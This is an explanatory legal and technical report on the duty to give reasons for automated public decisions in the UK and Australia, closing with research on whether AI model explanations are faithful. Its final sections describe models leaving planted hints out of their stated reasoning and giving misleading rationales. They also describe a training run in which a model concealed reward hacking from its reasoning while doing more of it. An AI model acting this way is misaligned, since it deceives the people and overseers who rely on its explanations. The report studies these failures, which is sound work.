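The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that an organisation making a solely automated decision must concisely explain why it reached that decision about that person. A general description of the system would not be enough, and Slaughter and May's commentary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*, stresses that repeating a privacy notice would not be either. The organisation should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, and should understand why the system did not choose any alternatives it considered.

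For Ms Novak, an obvious alternative would be to grant her claim, as an assessing subagent voted to do. An explanation that covered that vote would come close to a good statement of reasons. In one respect it would go further, because a committee does not normally have to explain why its minority lost.

She could also ask for human intervention after the refusal. Under the draft, the reviewer should have the original evidence and consider anything new she sends. The authority would normally have one month to act. Human review might help her more than an explanation would, because a reviewer with the whole file could find the physiotherapist's letter that the summary left out.

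### The gap when an official takes part

All these safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose an official spends half an hour on Ms Novak's claim, thinks carefully about the medical summary and could change the result. If that counts as meaningful involvement, Article 22C does not apply and she has no right to an explanation under that article, even though an automated summary determined what the official knew.

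Drawing the line here is arguably reasonable, because Article 22C makes up for the lack of a human decision-maker, and Ms Novak had one. But the official may not know what a subagent left out.

Other duties partly fill the gap. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), published by a London public-sector innovation body with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that many decisions outside the rules on solely automated decisions still carry transparency and human review obligations. Data protection law also gives people a right to copies of their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. That right would probably cover the medical summary, but Ms Novak would have to know or guess that the summary existed. The authority must still give reasons where a statute or the common law requires them, although the *Porter* standard does not require it to list the tools its officials used.

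### Two AI tools behind each asylum decision

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI in this way for asylum claims. The most detailed account is *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that opposes the practice. It draws on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information responses.

One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country using the department's policy information. Both generate new text rather than only retrieving passages, so either can omit or reframe a fact that matters. The search tool became available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026.

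This arrangement is simpler than a pipeline because it has no orchestrator or assessing subagents, and a caseworker makes the decision. But the tools do almost the same work as two of Ms Novak's subagents, the one that summarises her doctors' letters and the one that searches the policy. It is therefore a useful example of how errors in early steps can affect a human decision.

The Home Office piloted the tools and published its evaluation in April 2025. It removed 9% of the case summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Among caseworkers, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5% were not confident in the search tool's accuracy. The 5% figure does not measure how often the search tool was wrong, because caseworkers may be confident in a fluent but bad answer if they cannot see what it left out.

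Checks on the summary tool in live use gave a worse result than the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked, about 22%, had failed. If the department chose those summaries at random, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But it has not published its marking form or its sampling results, so a "failure" could be anything from a wrong date to a missing account of torture, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

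According to Open Rights Group, the department's experts made such checks on only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The group also says the system used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so these error rates are better evidence about this system than about AI summaries in general.

Some mistakes in a summary are easier than others for the claimant to detect from the refusal letter. Suppose a claimant described a threat from an uncle and the summary attributed it to a neighbour. If the letter repeats the mistake, the claimant can see it and object. If the summary leaves out the threat, the letter may not mention it, and the claimant cannot tell whether the caseworker considered it unimportant or never knew about it. The letter could still be an honest account of the caseworker's grounds.

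Claimants have little chance to catch such an omission before the decision. Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them when it uses the tools.

### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

In March 2026 the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded that aspects of this practice were likely to be unlawful. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, from the chambers of two of them, summarises their advice. The full text is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. It is an argument by lawyers for a campaigning client, based on public information, and it binds nobody. Its main points nevertheless rest on familiar rules of administrative law:

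- **Fairness.** Claimants should know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and how, and should receive the text it produces.
- **Relevant evidence.** A caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the interview may fail to consider something that the law requires them to consider.
- **Errors of fact.** A decision based on a materially inaccurate summary may be unlawful for that reason alone.
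- **Enquiry.** The department must find out enough about the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions, under what lawyers call the *Tameside* duty.

The barristers also criticise the department for not following the government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI in the public sector. This criticism has less legal force because the Playbook is policy, not legislation, but they argue that it should influence how courts apply existing duties.

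The department's best argument is that officials decide the claims and the tools only assist them. This could take the decisions outside Article 22C, and it means that a person with the proper authority makes each refusal. It would also largely answer the point about relevant evidence if caseworkers read the full transcript as well as the summary.

But the barristers found no clear guidance that requires caseworkers to consider all the original material, and no way to trace a statement in a summary back to its place in the transcript. The tool is also meant to save time, and much of that saving would disappear if caseworkers read everything. The argument that officials decide is therefore convincing about who made the decision, but less so about whether that person had the evidence they needed.

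The fairness point is probably the strongest, and the unfairness would be easy to remedy. Claimants could correct the summary if the Home Office sent it to them before deciding, as they already do with the interview record. Ms Novak's authority could do the same with the summary of her medical letters.

### A refusal based on a missing document

In July 2026 a judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, questioned a refusal letter that cited a policy document nobody could find. The Law Platform describes the case, drawing on a report in The Guardian.

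A Moroccan woman had claimed asylum with her child. She said she had suffered a forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse, and she feared that her husband would kill her if she returned. In its letter refusing the claim, the Home Office said that a Country Policy Information Note dated July 2021 showed that Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her position.

The judge could not find the note, and neither public records nor the Home Office's own country policy team could confirm that it existed. He concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN [country policy and information note] has ever existed". He compared relying on it to relying on "bogus evidence" and treated that reliance as a serious procedural irregularity.

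The judge wrote that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that it would be "an extremely serious failing" if AI had invented the document. He did not find that anyone had used AI. The reported ruling also does not link the mistake to the policy search tool or establish whether a caseworker used an ordinary chatbot.

Human error remains possible. The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco that it had not disclosed during the proceedings, and a caseworker might have confused this note with a published one. That mistake would explain the wrong title more easily than the letter's conclusion, because the internal note did not describe Morocco as generally safe for women facing domestic violence or forced marriage. The department's spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI, and the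 woman's appeal was ongoing in July.

For the duty to give reasons, the origin of the false reference matters less than the fact that the letter, on its face, did much of what *Porter* requires. It dealt with a main issue, whether Morocco could protect her, and gave a specific source for its conclusion. The claimant could understand why she had lost. If the caseworker believed that the note existed, the reasons given may even have been the actual grounds for the decision. The fault was in the evidence, and a reader could discover it only by looking for the document.

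A pipeline could automatically check that every document cited in a letter exists, and running one without that check would be careless. But the check would catch only the crudest mistakes. In Ms Novak's case, the drafting subagent might cite a real policy passage that does not support its claim, or one that supports the claim but played no part in the vote.

### The standard for lawyers who use AI

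UK courts have said more about false references in lawyers' documents than in officials' letters. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. The Upper Tribunal warned in *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025) that language models can fabricate judgments "complete with false citations".

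In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal said that a solicitor who delegates work to a colleague remains responsible for its accuracy. It also said that a supervisor who fails to ensure that a junior's work contains no false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

These rulings enforce lawyers' professional duties, so they do not decide whether an official's letter is lawful or what reasons it must contain. Their reasoning about delegation still seems relevant to an official who signs a pipeline's draft, because the official chose to rely on work they did not do and is better placed than Ms Novak to check it. It would be odd for the tribunal to expect her lawyer to verify every source in her appeal but expect less of the department that refused her. However, a lawyer who failed to check might face a disciplinary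 referral, while a department that failed to check would usually just have to decide the claim again.

The Moroccan case bears more directly on whether AI may write a statement of reasons, but the judge did not have to decide that question. His criticism would apply equally to an official who had invented the note without AI.

### What public bodies must know about their tools

UK courts generally review automated systems under the ordinary rules for public decisions. One rule is that a decision must not be irrational, even if a computer produced it. In *Johnson* (2020), four working mothers challenged how Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, counted their wages. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them early, and the system could count two months' wages in one month. The government objected to making exceptions in a largely automated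 system, but the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to solve the problem was irrational.

Fairness can also require an authority to let people test a model. In *Eisai* (2008), the body that advises the National Health Service on medicines used a spreadsheet model to judge whether Alzheimer's drugs were worth their cost, and gave a drug company a read-only copy. The Court of Appeal held that the company needed a working version so that it could change the inputs and see how the results changed. The case concerned a formal consultation with a well-resourced company, so a court might well not give a benefit claimant the same access to a pipeline. But it shows that being able to read a system's output is not always enough to challenge it.

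*Bridges* (2020) remains the leading case on AI. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to scan crowds and compare faces with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected. The Court of Appeal held this use unlawful, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but held that this did not relieve the force of its own duty.

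The police had pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The Court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces. A court would probably also reject a public authority's argument that an official's signature excuses its ignorance of a pipeline's errors.

The next such ruling after *Bridges* was *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), which came more than five years later, according to *AI and Policing*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon. It concerned the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. In both cases, the software produced a possible match, and an officer then decided whether to approach someone in the street. Because the software did not write reasons for a decision, the disputes were about controlling a tool rather than whether a statement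 of reasons was true.

*Bridges* applies to a pipeline only by inference, but the equality duty covers benefits authorities as well as the police, and disability is a protected characteristic. Before using the pipeline, Ms Novak's authority should therefore check whether it makes more mistakes about certain disabled claimants, such as those who can walk 80 metres on a good day and 20 on a bad one. If the pipeline's summaries tend to record only the better figure, reviewing letters one at a time is unlikely to reveal the pattern, because each letter will be consistent with its summary.

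## What have Australian courts and lawmakers required of automated decisions?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Each letter concerned one person, but a huge number of them used the same faulty calculation. The scheme prompted most of the reforms that Australia is now considering. It relied on data matching and arithmetic rather than AI, so any lesson for a pipeline of AI agents is an inference.

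### How Robodebt calculated debts

*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), by an independent member of parliament, reports that the scheme calculated debts for more than 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. Unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, but tax office records usually show what an employer paid over a whole year. The scheme's software compared the tax records with the earnings people had reported and prompted them to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual fortnightly income.

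A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then claim a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record would show $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including those on the benefit. The software would calculate that the student had failed to report $1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit and had to repay much of it.

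In the first letters, the department asked people to check their income details online. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised these letters. Early versions left out a dedicated helpline's number and did not tell people they could ask for more time. They also did not clearly explain that the software would average the yearly figure if nobody corrected it. Someone who later received a debt notice might therefore know how much to repay, but not how the department had calculated it.

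Section 1229 of the Social Security Act 1991 already required a debt notice to give the reason for the debt and briefly explain the circumstances that led to it. A short, accurate explanation would have been that the department did not know what the person had earned in those fortnights, so it had assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. That explanation would have undermined the department's claim, because it needed evidence that the person owed the money and had only an assumption.

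### What the courts decided

The department calculated that Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, owed about $2,750 from a student benefit, and it took her tax refund towards the debt. After she sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the department checked her actual earnings and found that she owed $1.48.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand invalid. According to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm*, Justice Jennifer Davies held that the government had no proper basis for concluding that Amato owed the sum it demanded. The government had consented to the orders, so the judge did not have to resolve a contested argument about automation, and iTnews overstated the ruling by calling it the "bad machine" precedent. An earlier test case produced no ruling because the department cancelled the woman's debt after she sued.

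The orders in *Amato* concerned evidence, not reasons, but the principle behind them should apply to any decision that depends on a finding of fact, whether a person or a machine makes the finding. If Ms Novak's file contained no measurement of how far she could walk, a subagent might fill the gap with the typical distance for people with her diagnosis. That would be very close to what Robodebt did, and a letter that stated the typical figure as her own would hide the substitution.

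In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a $112 million settlement and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. It had claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million. The judge's task was to assess whether the settlement was fair to the people who had sued, so this judgment does not set a standard for automated reasons either.

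### Would proper reasons have exposed the error sooner?

There is a good case that reasons would have helped people challenge the department's decisions. A person who learned that the department had guessed their fortnightly income could have replied, without knowing any law, that they were out of work at the time. The department would have found it even harder to meet a duty to set out its findings and the evidence for them, like the one in section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act, because it had no evidence of fortnightly earnings to cite.

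Some people in government knew about the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not fit the legislation. From early 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside debts because averaging did not prove them. The government did not appeal to a court or stop averaging. It could ignore these rulings quite easily because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level and each one settled only a single case. Justice Murphy later observed that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing against them.

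So an enforced duty to give reasons would probably have helped many people, especially those who paid without disputing the debt. It is less clear that such a duty would have ended the scheme much earlier. That would have required someone to take a case to judgment, and the department could cancel the debt of anyone who tried.

Robodebt is also an easier case than a pipeline in one respect, because the grounds for a debt were not hard to discover. Anyone who knew the rule could describe the averaging in a sentence, but the department did not explain it clearly to the people affected. An authority that used a pipeline might be willing to tell Ms Novak why the assessing subagents preferred one medical letter to another, but be unable to find out.

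### From the Royal Commission to a promised framework

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Kate Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) quotes the commission's call for "a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission asked for a clear route to review, plain-language information on departments' websites about how they automate decisions, and access to the rules and algorithms so independent experts could examine them. In Recommendation 17.2, it proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

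Most of this concerns systems rather than individual decisions. That focus suits Robodebt, where an expert who saw the averaging rule could have identified the fault in every case at once. Publishing the prompts and workflow of Ms Novak's pipeline could expose a badly worded test for condition A, but it would not show her why she lost.

The government accepted both recommendations but has not implemented them, according to the speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in late 2024 and took responses until January 2025. As Perry notes, the paper covered AI and machine learning as well as systems that follow fixed rules, so a future framework could apply to pipelines of AI agents. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of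 automated decision-making, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Her department was still consulting in September.

Until there is legislation, agencies have policies and guidance. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, updated in March 2025, is voluntary. The government's policy on responsible use of AI, revised in December 2025, requires agencies to name an accountable official for each use of AI and to keep an internal register. Chaney objects that the policy omits systems without AI, which make up most government automation, and that it is hard to enforce. Ms Novak's pipeline runs on AI models, so the policy would cover it, but the difficulty of enforcement would still affect her. An accountable official is of little use to her if she cannot find out who it is or make them answer.

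### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises it as a single standard for the whole government, under which agencies would be open about where they automate decisions, humans would have to oversee high-risk decisions and could override them, and people would have a fast right to review. It is a private member's bill, which the government did not propose, and such bills rarely pass without government support. According to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support this one because it is developing its own safeguards.

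The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation has determined an outcome. It would also create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Ombudsman. At least 23 agencies were using automated decisions, and only four said so explicitly on their websites.

The bill grew out of the policy paper that Chaney published in March, which covers explanations in more detail. Chaney writes that anyone affected by an automated decision should receive reasons in plain English, and a technical explanation if they ask for one. Chaney adds that some AI tools may be unable to explain their decisions meaningfully, and that using them may be unlawful. Because a language model can always produce an explanation, this test would exclude almost nothing unless it required explanations to be true as well as understandable.

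The paper calls for a person to be responsible for deploying the system and for how it works. In high-risk uses, it also calls for a person to check each decision and be able to change it. The person responsible for Ms Novak's pipeline could do that job well without knowing about her case. Only someone checking her decision could notice that the physiotherapist's letter was missing, and only if they also checked her original evidence.

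The paper sorts uses of automation by risk and does not propose a general ban on automating discretionary judgments. A use would count as high-risk if, for example, it significantly affected someone's rights, was very complex or had very little human oversight. An agency might have to abandon some uses, such as those likely to be unlawful.

The paper also recommends publishing "system weights". For a scoring formula, these might show that age counts for two points and a recent fall for five. No one can read a language model's weights this way, so publishing the instructions to each subagent and the test results would be much more informative.

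### Automating discretion in aged care and disability support

The dispute over discretion already arises in aged care, where a human assessor examines an older person and enters the findings into a program that determines the level of support. The Medical Republic reports that for most of a year, staff could not override the result even when they believed it was wrong. The government later allowed corrections, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

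Under this arrangement, an assessor can discuss the evidence, but a program produces the outcome. She could explain why she recorded that a man needed help with washing, but not why the program gave him less support than before. According to Chaney's paper, written before that correction, a reviewer could only assess the man again and put the new answers through the same program.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, is moving in a similar direction. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), former human rights commissioner Edward Santow and his colleague Sarah Sacher examined a bill then before parliament. As it stood in June, the bill expressly allowed the agency that runs the scheme to automate decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgment. It also removed the regular internal review of automated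 decisions by a more senior officer, and let the agency's chief executive intervene when they saw fit. Santow and Sacher accepted that computers are well suited to decisions with one right answer, but thought there was no single right answer to what support a disabled person needs.

Parliament passed the legislation in August, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, amid denials about automation.

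Santow and Sacher also objected that the bill narrowed which aspects of a person's life the agency could consider. Perry had worried a year earlier that governments attracted by the savings might write laws with less discretion so that machines could apply them. A narrower test is easier to explain, so letters might become clearer and more accurate while the decisions took less account of the person. If the legislation made walking distance the only relevant fact, for example, Ms Novak's authority could fully explain its decision to her without having considered her pain.

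### The new duty in the Privacy Act

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Gregor, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Decision Making*, explain that the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. The privacy policy must then state:

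- the kinds of personal information that the programs use
- the kinds of decisions that they make alone
- the kinds of decisions to which they contribute substantially and directly.

The Act also covers most federal agencies. The duty is broader in one way than the EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions, because it still applies when an official is involved. Ms Novak's authority would probably have to disclose its pipeline even if an official studied every file.

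But the privacy policy would not have to include much detail. A sentence saying that computer programs use medical records to help assess mobility payments might be enough. The authority could write that sentence before she applied, and it would apply equally to a claimant who succeeded. A statement of reasons, however, has to connect her evidence with the two conditions and show why she failed. Reading the policy might at least prompt her to ask for one.

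The government has also indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about how an automated decision was made, which would be closer to the right in the GDPR. It had not released details of the reform when Gregor and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

### Reasons written with AI

Australian tribunals limit their own use of AI more strictly than the law limits its use by the departments whose decisions they review. The Administrative Review Tribunal reviews many federal decisions and can replace them with its own. Its code of conduct forbids members to use generative AI for guidance on the outcome, for any part of their reasons, or for feedback on reasons they have written. In a June 2026 speech, the tribunal's president, Kyrou (2026), said that members who shared their decision-making with an AI application would act inconsistently with their oath of office. He knew of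 no Australian judge or tribunal member who had faced criticism for deciding with AI.

A guide that Australia's chief justices published in March 2026 bans generative AI from judicial decision-making but permits "supportive uses". Kyrou points out that the guide does not define this term. The Federal Court has been investigating tools that would turn material from people without lawyers into a chronological statement of their claims. The subagent that summarises Ms Novak's medical letters does a similar job. If such a tool left out a claim and nobody noticed, the judge could fail to address it even when writing all of the reasons personally.

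Tasmania's parole board restricted what Susan Neill-Fraser could say in public about her conviction for murdering her partner. She has always maintained her innocence. *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the board relied partly on a document in which its secretary cited legal decisions that did not exist and that AI had probably invented. In September 2026, a few months after the speech, the state conceded the case and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the parole conditions invalid. Neill-Fraser had lived under such restrictions for most of two years.

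As in the case of the Moroccan asylum seeker, the reasons may have been an honest account of what the board believed. The fault arose when the secretary passed the document to the board and nobody there looked up the cases. An official who signs a pipeline's draft would be in much the same position. Because the state conceded, the court did not have to decide whether a board may use AI to prepare its reasons, or whether this board could have justified the same conditions with real authorities. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that an independent review of the board will cover inaccurate AI material.

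Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which are the bodies that might catch such mistakes. She also mentions the fear of "cognitive surrender", in which students who leave their assignments to a model never learn to research and write. Officials who no longer had to write reasons might lose the same skills and become less able to tell when a draft is wrong.

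### If Ms Novak's benefit were Australian

No Australian court has ruled on a refusal by a pipeline, so the current law applies to Ms Novak's case only by inference. If hers were a federal benefit, she could probably request a written statement of reasons under section 13 of the ADJR Act, or under the equivalent rule for decisions the tribunal reviews. The statement would have to cover both conditions, and after *Wingfoot* an authority would be unwise to offer reasons other than those it had acted on. *Amato* suggests that a finding that nothing in her file supported could not justify the refusal, however well written the letter was. After *Pintarich*, the authority would also need either an official who had actually decided the claim or legislation that treated the computer's decision as an official's. From 10 December its privacy policy should disclose that it uses such programs, but no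 general law would require it to tell her that one had assessed her claim. If she could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, a member would consider her evidence afresh and write the reasons without generative AI. That might well be her best remedy, because it would not depend on finding out why the subagents had voted as they did.

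## Do the reasons an AI model writes reflect what determined its output?

Suppose one of the subagents assessing Ms Novak's claim votes to refuse it, and writes that it accepted her doctor's figure of 80 metres over the physiotherapist's 30 because the doctor examined her more recently. Researchers have several ways to test whether a stated reason like this determined the model's output. They mostly study a single model responding to exam questions or short case descriptions. None of the experiments below involved a real decision by a public authority, so any conclusion about her letter is an inference from them.

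### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the model's output. It is plausible if a reader would find it convincing, and correct if its facts and rules are right. The subagent's sentence is plausible, because caseworkers often prefer recent examinations, and it may be correct about the dates. It would still be unfaithful if the subagent would have accepted whichever letter came first in the file. If the subagent misread "18 metres" as "80" and voted on that basis, a note citing 80 metres would be faithful but incorrect.

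An official can check the dates against the file, but rereading the sentence will never show whether the dates affected the vote.

People treat two kinds of model-written text as reasons. A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer, and a self-explanation is the account it gives of an answer. A statement of reasons is closer to a self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that self-explanations come from genuine introspection, partly because bias, invention or a tendency to agree with the user can lead a model to produce a coherent but misleading rationale. Rystrøm and colleagues note that scholars are asking what a legal right to an explanation is worth if the available explanations only approximate the decision after the fact.

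### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this version:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but first state that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, which they pick at random from those the model did not give.
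3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They planted cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion, that systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Young, the company's researchers planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard exams. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a longer explanation does not necessarily reveal more of what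 determined the answer.

Both models are now old, but Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in their working in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was 53.9%, one of the lowest, for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. A caseworker's note reading "probably a refusal" on Ms Novak's file would be a hint of this kind.

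Young also searched the working and the final answers for keywords acknowledging the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a letter based on the final answer could omit an influence that appears in the log.

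These percentages are less precise than they look. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an answer, which the model then evaluates on its merits.

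The test may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are swayed by planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. That is an improvement in the models' answers, but it doesn't show that their explanations have become more faithful.

### Editing the working

Another approach is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the model was relying on what it had written. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then having the model answer from the altered text.

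Young summarises the main finding as a large variation between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) emphasises that models could still reach the right answer when the working stopped early or contained errors. Lanham and colleagues also used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides useful information in its exact choice of words, and found no sign that such information contributed much to accuracy.

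An authority could run the same test on Ms Novak's claim by changing the subagent's note from 80 metres to 40, which would satisfy condition A, and asking for the vote again. If the subagent still found that she failed condition A, the figure in the note probably did not determine its vote.

The result would need careful interpretation, because the subagent might have gone back to the doctor's letter and found the original figure. An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the written steps, but it does not show that the steps were false. An experienced official may likewise know the answer before writing out the analysis, and the analysis may still give the official's actual reasons.

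Models also seem to rely more on their written reasoning when they split a question into smaller ones before answering. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the models' answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did. This gives some support to asking each assessing subagent for separate findings on conditions A and B before it votes.

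Some steps can be faithful by design. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a short program, which then produces the answer. Such a program could compare 80 metres with the 50-metre limit, and its code would show how it reached the result. But it could not decide whether to believe the doctor or the physiotherapist, which is the real dispute in Ms Novak's case.

Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps of the reasoning and tracks how the answer and the internal states change, to find where in the chain the steps have the most influence. Other researchers search the internal states for information that the written reasoning leaves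 out, such as whether the answer is likely to be right.

Such measurements might eventually reveal influences that no one thought to test for, but for now they are of little use to most authorities. An authority that buys access to a closed commercial model receives only the model's text. Even if it could see the model's internal numbers, someone would still have to explain the patterns in them in terms that Ms Novak or a judge could understand.

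### Predicting the model's next answer

The most encouraging results come from testing whether a reader can use an explanation to predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. This should be possible if the explanation reveals how the model decides. For example, someone who read that the subagent preferred the more recent examination should expect a different vote if the physiotherapist had seen Ms Novak last.

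Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a person or situation and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in at most two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once with the explanation and once without it.

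The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors were right in 70 of 100 cases without the explanations and in 80 with them. The explanations reduced their mistakes by a third, from 30 to 20, so the score is 33%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the predictors.

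The models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores varied a lot by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The figure for moral dilemmas should concern a benefits authority, because contested claims often depend on judgement.

A plausible explanation might help a reader predict a model's answers even if it did not describe what happened inside the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, the average score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from an unrelated model. The researchers reasonably conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model given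 only the question and the answer provided most of the benefit, so a good score on this test is mainly evidence that the explanations are sensible.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, and up to 15% for the smallest, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

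A public authority that gave such an explanation would state a neutral principle for a decision that depended on sex. But this was not the usual pattern. In the income questions, explanations misled more often when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes in sex or race made no real difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts, and were not hiding prejudice.

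### When training penalises the reasoning

The models in these experiments had no particular incentive to leave anything out of their explanations, but training can create one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

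According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change.

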